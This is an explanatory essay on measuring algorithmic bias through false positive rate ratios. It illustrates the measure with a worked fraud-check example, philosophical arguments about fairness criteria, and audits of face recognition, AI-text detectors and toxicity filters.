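The agency's 40% cut-off makes sense if a wrong investigation does 2 units of harm and a missed cheat does 3, because 2/(2 + 3) is 40%. Suppose people in group B have fewer savings, so a wrongly delayed payment hurts them twice as much. Their cut-off should then be 4/(4 + 3), or 57%. The agency would flag only those in group B who score 70%, and the group's false positive rate would be 14.3%, below group A's 19.2%. The FPR ratio would be 0.74, which fails the 0.8 threshold, even though the gap comes from accounting for the greater harm to group B.

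Long thinks that pre-trial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities. That greater harm, rather than the difference in base rates, could justify a higher cut-off for them. A high false positive rate can add to the harm. If officials wrongly detain many members of one community, each further detention may do more damage, and outsiders may start to treat the whole community as suspect. Long accepts that this could also justify a higher cut-off.

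Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the harms are the same for everyone and that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so the right cut-off is a 25% risk. They estimate that equalizing false positive rates in the Broward County data would require cut-offs of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps the two figures, but its explanation shows which is which.) Officials would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. If most violence happens within communities, Black residents would suffer most of the resulting crime.

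So it matters whose interests count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2019 that an audit should weigh all the benefits and harms to a racial minority, including those to potential victims of crime. Hellman thinks the relevant comparison is only between the Black and white people whom the algorithm scores. A person wrongly held in jail still has a legitimate complaint even if the neighbours are safer, but officials who ignore the neighbours will choose the wrong cut-off.

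### Coins, rooms and people

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to settle which disparity matters with an example designed to rule out any suspicion of unfairness. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other method could be expected to do better, although the predictor will still make mistakes because coin flips are random.

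| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| All errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor meets calibration within groups but fails the other ten statistical criteria that Hedden lists, including Hellman's. Its FPR ratio is 0.75, so it would fail a threshold of 0.8 even though the base rates are equal. The false positive rates differ because Room B has more coins with a chance of heads close to 50%, and their flips are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, because a fair predictor can violate them all.

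One example is enough to show that fairness does not always require equal false positive rates. It is weaker evidence about an actual audit, as Hedden partly acknowledges, because the rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect which coins people get. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar risks than the two rooms do. Hedden allows that violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, for instance that a score relies on a stand-in for race.

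*People are not coins* (Hertweck et al., 2023), a direct reply to Hedden, argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Each coin in Hedden's example is labelled with its own true chance of landing heads, but a classifier has to estimate a benefit claimant's risk from other people's records. Somebody chose which records to use and which similarities between people matter, and those choices can be unfair.

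Hedden has a second version that uses real people, to answer the objection that people are not coins. It starts with any calibrated prediction about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, and assigns them to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. The assignment to rooms is still random, though, while race and nationality affect people's schooling, income and contact with the police.

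Hedden would attribute that unfairness to society, not the predictor, and would often prefer to address it by other means. Hedden compares it to a congestion charge, which is harder on poor drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Hedden admits that this advice may be impractical, because the company or local authority that designs an algorithm usually cannot change taxes or pay reparations.

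Hedden's example does not rule out calibration, but Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration is also compatible with discrimination, as in the example of the official who ignored white defendants' arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could discriminate in a similar way by scoring applicants only by zip code, then refusing creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas.

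Calibration can require a predictor to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated predictor then scores people by their room. Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration rather than ignore the room.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a compromise called Spanning, a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds in more than trivial cases. *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* (2025) rejects the whole approach. It argues that researchers list possible statistical arrangements and treat them as definitions of fairness, when they should first decide what fairness requires. This criticism is reasonable for an audit that reports whichever ratio its software computes, but an auditor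 who has chosen a principle still needs a measurement to check whether it is met.

### Changing the pool

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a simpler problem, that the false positive rate depends on who is in the pool. Suppose prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws in a way that mostly affects Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so judges release them all before trial. The extra arrests increase the number of actual negatives but not the number of people wrongly detained, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls.

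The effect can be large. In the fraud check, suppose the agency starts scoring 400 more claimants from group B, each with a 10% risk, and flags none of them.

| Group B | Before | After adding 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people | 630 | 990 |
| Honest people flagged | 270 | 270 |
| FPR | 42.9% | 27.3% |
| FPR ratio (A ÷ B) | 0.449 | 0.71 |
| False negative rate | 10.8% | 19.5% |
| Selection rate | 60.0% | 42.9% |
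| PPV | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The agency treats the original 1,000 people as before. Adding 550 such people instead of 400 would take the ratio just past 0.8. None of the new people is flagged, so the PPV does not change. The scores are also still calibrated.

A defender of the FPR can answer that it still correctly describes the new pool, in which an honest person is less likely to face a check. Even so, the auditor has to choose the pool carefully and apply the same entry rules to every group. If the agency scores only suspicious claimants from group A but every claimant from group B, comparing their false positive rates is misleading. The choice of pool also affects the false positive rate of HMRC's travel-data checks. The rate of about 0.2% counts all families on Child Benefit, including those with no travel records to match, and would be higher if it counted only families who had flown.

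### When the record is wrong

The accuracy of a false positive rate depends on the record of who was actually negative. In criminal justice, this record usually consists of arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what suspects do. Hellman recalls *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which Oklahoma used drunk-driving arrests to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, suggesting that the police arrested reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

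Biased labels can distort both calibration and the FPR. Suppose the agency's records are correct for group A, but at every score, a fifth of the people it recorded as cheats in group B were honest.

| Group B | According to the records | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people | 630 | 704 |
| Honest people flagged | 270 | 336 |
| FPR | 42.9% | 47.7% |
| FPR ratio (A ÷ B) | 0.449 | 0.40 |
| Risk of people who score 40% | 40% | 32% |
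| Risk of people who score 70% | 70% | 56% |

The scores look calibrated but overstate every risk in group B. With accurate scores and the same 40% cut-off, the agency would flag only the people in group B whose true risk is 56%. Group B's false positive rate would be 18.8%, compared with 19.2% for group A, so nearly all of the disparity would disappear.

An auditor who saw only the agency's records could not know this, because an agency with perfect labels could have identical records, with the same calibration and the same FPR ratio of 0.449. If the labels are biased, equalizing the recorded false positive rates would move the agency in the right direction, but not by the right amount. If the labels are accurate, the same change would excuse some people in group B from investigation while equally risky people in group A were still investigated.

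In Amsterdam's welfare model, the false positive rate for Dutch applicants was 0.59 times the rate for non-Dutch applicants. The recorded base rates, 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, would alone produce a ratio of about 0.6 if the flags were equally reliable and the model caught the same share of actual positives in both groups. But those base rates came from staff deciding which past cases were "investigation-worthy", so the main question is whether they used that label equally readily for both groups.

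Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the label objection to estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy. Using causal inference methods, they find racial bias in the COMPAS data and find that common prediction models, including the type they take COMPAS to be, make it worse. They then add fairness constraints and conclude that these need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. If rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts rearrests less well may still predict crime just as well or better.

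This weakens any claim that fairness must reduce accuracy, but it does not show that fairness never does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests for violent offences to estimate that equal false positive rates would raise violent crime by 7%. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial make-up of these arrests, unlike that of drug arrests, matches what victims report. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also reject the assumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. That is a good reason to doubt the base rates, but it does not establish how far an auditor should correct them.

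Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that the state should not use predictions of those risks to justify coercion. Where officials can measure risk reliably, Mayson would have them respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

### Six measures compared

Each measure in the table describes a different aspect of the fraud check. The last row is based on the assumption that a wrong investigation does 2 units of harm in both groups.

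| Measure | Question | Who bears the error | Data needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | How likely is an honest person to get a flag? | Honest people who are flagged | Flags, and the truth about honest people who were left alone | 19.2% | 42.9% |
| False negative rate | How likely is a cheat to escape? | The public (in an aid programme, people who miss out) | Flags, and the truth about cheats who were left alone | 31.8% | 10.8% |
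| PPV | How likely is a flag to be right? | Honest people who are flagged, and staff who waste time | The truth about flagged people only | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Calibration | Does a score mean the same risk in each group? | People whose risk the score overstates | Scores, and the truth about people at every score | Yes | Yes |
| Selection rate | How likely is anyone to get a flag? | Everyone flagged, guilty or not | Flags only | 30.0% | 60.0% |
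| Expected harm | How much harm should an honest person expect? | Honest people, according to how badly a flag hurts them | The FPR, plus an estimate of the harm in each group | 0.38 | 0.86 |

All of them also need a record of each person's group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) explain the distinction behind the data column in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*. An auditor can compare selection rates knowing only people's groups and the decisions, but comparing true positive rates also requires the true labels. PPV is in between, because it requires the truth only about the people the agency investigates, which the agency learns anyway. That makes PPV easy to measure, but it doesn't measure honest people's risk of being flagged.

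Fairlearn recommends comparing selection rates when the auditor knows that the data contain biases, and equalized odds when the labels are sound and false positives and false negatives matter about equally. This is sensible, but comparing selection rates avoids biased labels only by ignoring the true outcomes. If one group has a higher rate of fraud, a fair and perfectly accurate fraud check would have unequal selection rates, even though it would have no false positives in either group.

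Expected harm is the closest of the six to what people care about, but also the hardest to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour separating the estimate of risk from the decision about what to do with it. An official might accept that a single parent and a childless defendant are equally risky and still set a higher cut-off for the parent, because detaining the parent would do more damage. They suggest randomized trials, where possible, to find out how a policy affects people. Without such evidence, an estimate of harm can be a guess, and an agency could choose one that suits it.

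Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) warn that regulators are setting a "fairness trap" by trying to define AI fairness or harmonize its many definitions. The table shows one reason to be cautious about requiring a single measure for everyone. The fraud check would nearly pass a rule that required equal PPVs but clearly fail one that required equal false positive rates.

### When the FPR ratio is informative

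The ratio of false positive rates is most useful when a flag is a burden that honest people should not have to bear, and when an auditor can find out who was honest without relying on the judgment of the people who run the system. Loan records are better than arrest records for this, because a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict. For a fraud check, the agency could have staff who do not know the claimants' groups or scores investigate a random sample of the people it did not flag. The auditor also needs every group to enter the pool under the same rules, and enough wrong flags to rule out chance.

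The next step is to compare the actual ratio with the one that base rates alone would produce. In the fraud check, base rates alone would produce 0.48, so they account for most of the disparity in the actual ratio of 0.449. If the ratio had been 0.2 with the same base rates, group B's flags would have to be much less reliable, or the classifier would have to catch a much larger share of group B's cheats. Either would be worth investigating. So would a higher false positive rate in the group with the lower base rate, though that group's cheats and honest members may just be harder to tell apart.

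Comparing two classifiers on the same people removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose another classifier catches as many cheats from each group as the agency's current one, but has false positive rates of 15% in group A and 20% in group B. The people and the base rates are the same, so the rise in the ratio from 0.449 to 0.75 must come from the change of classifier. Both false positive rates are also lower, so the agency can reduce the disparity without investigating more honest people in either group.

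## What the measure has shown in face recognition and text screening

Testers of face recognition software regularly publish the ratio of the highest group false positive rate to the lowest. This software is easier to audit than fraud checks because testers usually know the correct answer for every case and base rates cannot explain the gaps they find.

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches the cut-off, the software classifies the photos as a match, meaning that they show the same person. A false match is a match between photos of two different people. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the software matches, so it is an FPR in which each actual negative is a pair of photos.

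In a face recognition test, the tester sets the base rate, which is the share of pairs that show the same person. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of different people and the software matches 10 of them, a false match rate of 1%. If the tester adds 100 same-person pairs and the software matches them all, 91% of its matches are correct. If the tester adds 1,000 instead, 99% are correct, but the false match rate is still 1%. In the fraud check, honest people in group B scored higher partly because they resembled the cheats, who were more common in that group. In face recognition, a similarity score depends only on the two photos, so a gap between groups has to come from the software, the photos or mistakes in the labels.

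The tester still has to decide which different people to pair. If software wrongly matches 1% of different-person pairs of the same sex and never mistakes a man for a woman, pairing people at random halves the measured false positive rate to 0.5%. An early study published by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested an algorithm built from three top performers in a government competition. The algorithm's measured accuracy depended on whether the pairs matched on race or sex, and so did the cut-off needed to keep the false positive rate steady.

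### NIST's 2019 study and the small-numbers objection

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) made these ratios well known. According to a NIST bulletin, the study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. Most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

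The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, objected that algorithms with large relative gaps could still have false match rates below 1%. This objection is fair for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but much weaker for a police search, which compares one photo with a whole database and could produce a false match with any photo in it.

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another, and everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the photo. If a search is simply a series of separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is as follows:

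| Photos in database | Lower-rate group | Higher-rate group | FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | Nearly 100% | 0.63 |

Rates that look negligible for one comparison become large in a search. The ratio also improves in the bigger databases, but only because nearly every search goes wrong. (Some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure them directly.)

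### The current results

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute now tests algorithms on pairs of good-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets each algorithm's cut-off to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%, or about one in 33,000, so that readers can compare algorithms at the same strictness.

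The most accurate algorithm in March 2025 wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Before rounding, the higher rate is 358 times the lower, so the FPR ratio is about 0.003. Even the lower rate is about twice the overall rate of 0.003%, so NIST presumably sets the cut-off on a different mix of pairs, including some that are easier to tell apart.

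Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 300, so the effects of region, sex and age seem roughly to compound. An audit of one characteristic at a time would have found a ratio of at most 23.

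The exact size of these ratios is doubtful, partly because chance has more effect on narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, and because cameras and lighting differ between countries. Labeling errors can also distort rates this low. Suppose one in 1,000 of a country's pairs labeled as different people actually show the same person under two names. Good software would match nearly all of these pairs, so the country's measured false positive rate would be about 0.1%, or 15 times the rate for the Eastern European men, even if the software made no real errors.

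The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. That gap gives a ratio of about 0.67, which still fails the four-fifths threshold.

The training photos probably explain part of the gap. Algorithms developed in East Asia tend to do better on East Asian faces, while Western ones tend to do better on white faces. Developers can apparently narrow the gap, since successive versions of some leading algorithms show much smaller relative gaps. In other developers' algorithms, the gaps have stayed the same or grown.

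A threshold of 0.8 does not show partial progress. If a developer cut the highest false match rate from 358 times the lowest to 36 times, the worst-off group would have about 90% fewer false matches, but the system would still fail. It would also fail at 1.5 times.

### Dividing by the geometric mean

Chance exaggerates the gap between the highest and lowest of 50 rates, so it helps that NIST also divides the highest rate by the average rate across all groups. It does this with both the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* rates. In the geometric mean, a group at ten times the typical rate and a group at a tenth of it cancel out.

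If chance made the lowest of 50 measured rates ten times too low, the max-to-min ratio would be ten times too high, but the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean would be only about 5% too high.

The arithmetic mean is less useful here because the group with the highest rate dominates it. With *n* groups, the highest rate is at most *n* times the arithmetic mean, so with five groups the ratio of the two cannot exceed 5, however high one group's rate is. The table shows false matches per 100,000 pairs in five groups for three invented algorithms.

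| Pattern | Rates | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ arithmetic mean | Highest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group spared | 1, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Rates spread out | 1, 10, 10, 10, 100 | 100 | 3.8 | 10 |
| One group singled out | 1, 1, 1, 1, 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 40 |

The max-to-min ratio is the same for all three algorithms, and only the other two columns distinguish an algorithm that fails one group from one that fails nearly everyone. The figure of 2.5 for the first algorithm may not be reassuring, since four of the five groups have the high rate.

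NIST also publishes the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and the groups' average distance from their geometric mean on a logarithmic scale. The second summary is 0.64 for both the first and third algorithms in the table. Most of the draft that NIST released for comment in 2022 evaluated statistics like these, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST still publishes all of them side by side.

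ISO/IEC 19795-10 is the international standard for measuring demographic differences in biometric systems. Its working draft proposed using the ratio of error rates to compare two groups, and the highest rate divided by the geometric mean to compare three or more. Division by zero is still a problem, because the geometric mean is zero if any group has no false matches.

### The UK's test of police face search

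British police can search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned a test of the search software, an algorithm made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is unusually informative because it gives the results for five cut-offs.

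The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from acting and extras agencies and the rest police cadets under 18. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photos, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate above the cut-off was a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one such candidate.

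| Cut-off | FPR, White | FPR, Black | FPR ratio | Difference | Searches that found a person who was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Undefined | 0 points | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6 points | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.5% | 0.007 | 5.5 points | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 0.10 | 21.3 points | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 51.0% | 0.23 | 39.4 points | 99.8% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, the Black false positive rate (5.5%) is nearly 140 times the White rate (0.04%). This multiple is very imprecise because the White rate's standard error is also 0.04%, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all the White false positives. But even if the true White rate were ten times higher, it would be only 0.07 times the Black rate, so the direction and rough size of the gap are not in doubt.

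The same software has a ratio of 0, 0.007, 0.10 or 0.23 depending on the cut-off, and all four fail the four-fifths threshold. The ratio comes closest to passing at a cut-off of 0.70, where half of all searches for a Black person who is not in the database return somebody else. Readers can therefore learn very little about how the software treats people from a ratio published without its cut-off.

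The Federation of American Scientists recounts an American dispute that also centred on a cut-off. The American Civil Liberties Union, using the default cut-off of 80%, reported that Amazon's face recognition software had matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots, and that the false matches fell disproportionately on people of colour. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, and that a database with a disproportionate number of people of colour would itself produce more false matches for them.

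In the British test, comparing ethnic groups alone hid the worst result, which was for Black women. At a match threshold of 0.80, their FPR was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men, 5.3% for Asian men, 3.0% for Asian women, 0.1% for White women and zero for White men. Because of that zero, both the ratio across the six groups and their geometric mean are 0. At 0.75 every group has some false positives, so both measures are usable again. Black women's rate of 38.5% is 24 times White men's 1.6% and 4.5 times the geometric mean.

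The laboratory treats software as equitable if the groups do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. It did not use the four-fifths threshold. Software can easily meet the significance condition when the test is small. At a setting of 0.85, the FPR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people of both sexes, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant.

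The test's estimates are also less precise than 3,914 independent searches would give, because each volunteer supplied about ten searches and photos of the same face tend to fail together. If the searches were spread evenly, about 1,100 were for Black volunteers. The standard error of their 5.5% rate would then be about 0.7 points if the searches were independent, but the laboratory reports 1.5 points.

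Raising the cut-off to 0.90 removed every false positive but shifted the disparity to false negatives. The search then missed 17% of the Black men and 1% of the Asian men who were in the database. An auditor who looked only at false positives would find no errors at this setting.

### Whom a false match harms

A police search can wrongly flag somebody in the database who looks like the person in the photo, whereas a fraud check can wrongly flag only the person it scores. The FPR for police searches counts searches instead of the people wrongly flagged, so the laboratory also counted the candidates.

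The laboratory weighted the searches to match police arrests, using figures in which Black women are about 1% of people arrested and White men 69%. At a cut-off of 0.70, Black women were 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men were 29%. With equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women's share was 37%. The laboratory concludes that whom the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

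The make-up of the database also affects the ratio, and the test database was artificially balanced. If the real custody photos follow the arrest figures, the police database has about 13 million photos of White men, more than 400 times as many as the test database, but only about six times as many photos of Black women as the test database. At any given cut-off, a real search for a White man would then have far more chances of returning a false match than a search in the test. The real ratio could therefore be much closer to parity than the measured one, even though Black women would be no less likely to be falsely matched.

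The volunteers' photos were also mostly sharp and well posed. Police often search with stills from security cameras, and errors are much more common with poor images.

### What the government did about it

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the public learned of it in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only a week before it responded, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

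Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office says that trained staff check every candidate and that a search result is intelligence, not evidence.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors who examined this safeguard in 2026 found that some investigators did not know that a search result was not evidence. Some had acted on a possible match without making enough further enquiries. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

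In Cognitec's defence, the police were using a 2020 version of its software. The company has updated it several times since, with improvements in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's test the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and had no false positives in any group across a wide range of cut-offs. The ratio between groups is therefore undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The result is clearly better than the old software's, but the true rate in a small group could still be above zero. If the test had the same 60 Black women as the Cognitec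 test, their true false positive rate could be as high as 0.5% counting their roughly 590 searches as independent, or 5% counting each woman only once.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of the technology and an independent body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). The regulator, the ICO, had already asked for more frequent checks in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), which calls on every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist.

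### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text makes a false positive when it labels a person's own writing as machine-written, which can lead to an accusation of cheating. Testers can again know the correct answer by using essays written before chatbots were available.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. The FPR ratio is about 0.08 and the difference is 56 percentage points, a severe disparity by both measures.

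The average does not show how much the detectors disagreed. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them. A student's risk of being flagged therefore depended heavily on which detector a teacher used, and a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay would have accused nearly every student.

The two sets of essays differed in the writers' ages and the tasks as well as in the writers' first language. The researchers partly addressed this objection by having ChatGPT edit the essays. When it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged about 12% of them. When it simplified the word choices in the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to about 57%. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words.

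A 2024 study by researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL, found that detectors need not have this bias. The detectors they trained on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, were nearly perfect and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But these detectors were tested on the same kind of essay they were trained on, an advantage that commercial detectors used on all kinds of homework don't have. Together, the studies support checking each detector on the kind of writing it will judge, because neither 61% nor zero is a safe guess for a detector in use today.

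### Toxicity filters, dialects and identity terms

Filters that look for abusive language are harder to test, because whether a message is offensive is a matter of judgment. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined classifiers trained on tweets that human annotators had labelled. One classifier wrongly marked about 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with about 9% of those in white-aligned English, a ratio of 0.2. (A program had inferred the dialect from the words, so the groups are themselves estimates.)

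The true disparity was probably larger. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once the researchers told them it was in African American English, which suggests that the original labels counted some harmless tweets as abuse. Such labels hide false positives, as biased investigators' records would in the fraud check.

Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google avoided this problem in 2018 by writing the test sentences themselves. They put identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" into fixed templates, some abusive and some harmless, so that each term appeared in the same sentences and had the same base rate. Like choosing the pairs in a face recognition test, this controls the test's makeup, so any gap in false positives has to come from the word's effect on the classifier. However, template sentences are simpler than real posts.

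They measured the disparity by adding up the absolute gaps between each term's FPR and the overall FPR. Unlike a ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, this total reflects every term, but it grows with the length of the list. If half the terms have an FPR of 5% and half 15%, against an overall 10%, the total is 0.5 for ten terms and 2.5 for fifty, although the classifier behaves the same way in both cases. Dividing by the number of terms gives 5 percentage points for both lists.
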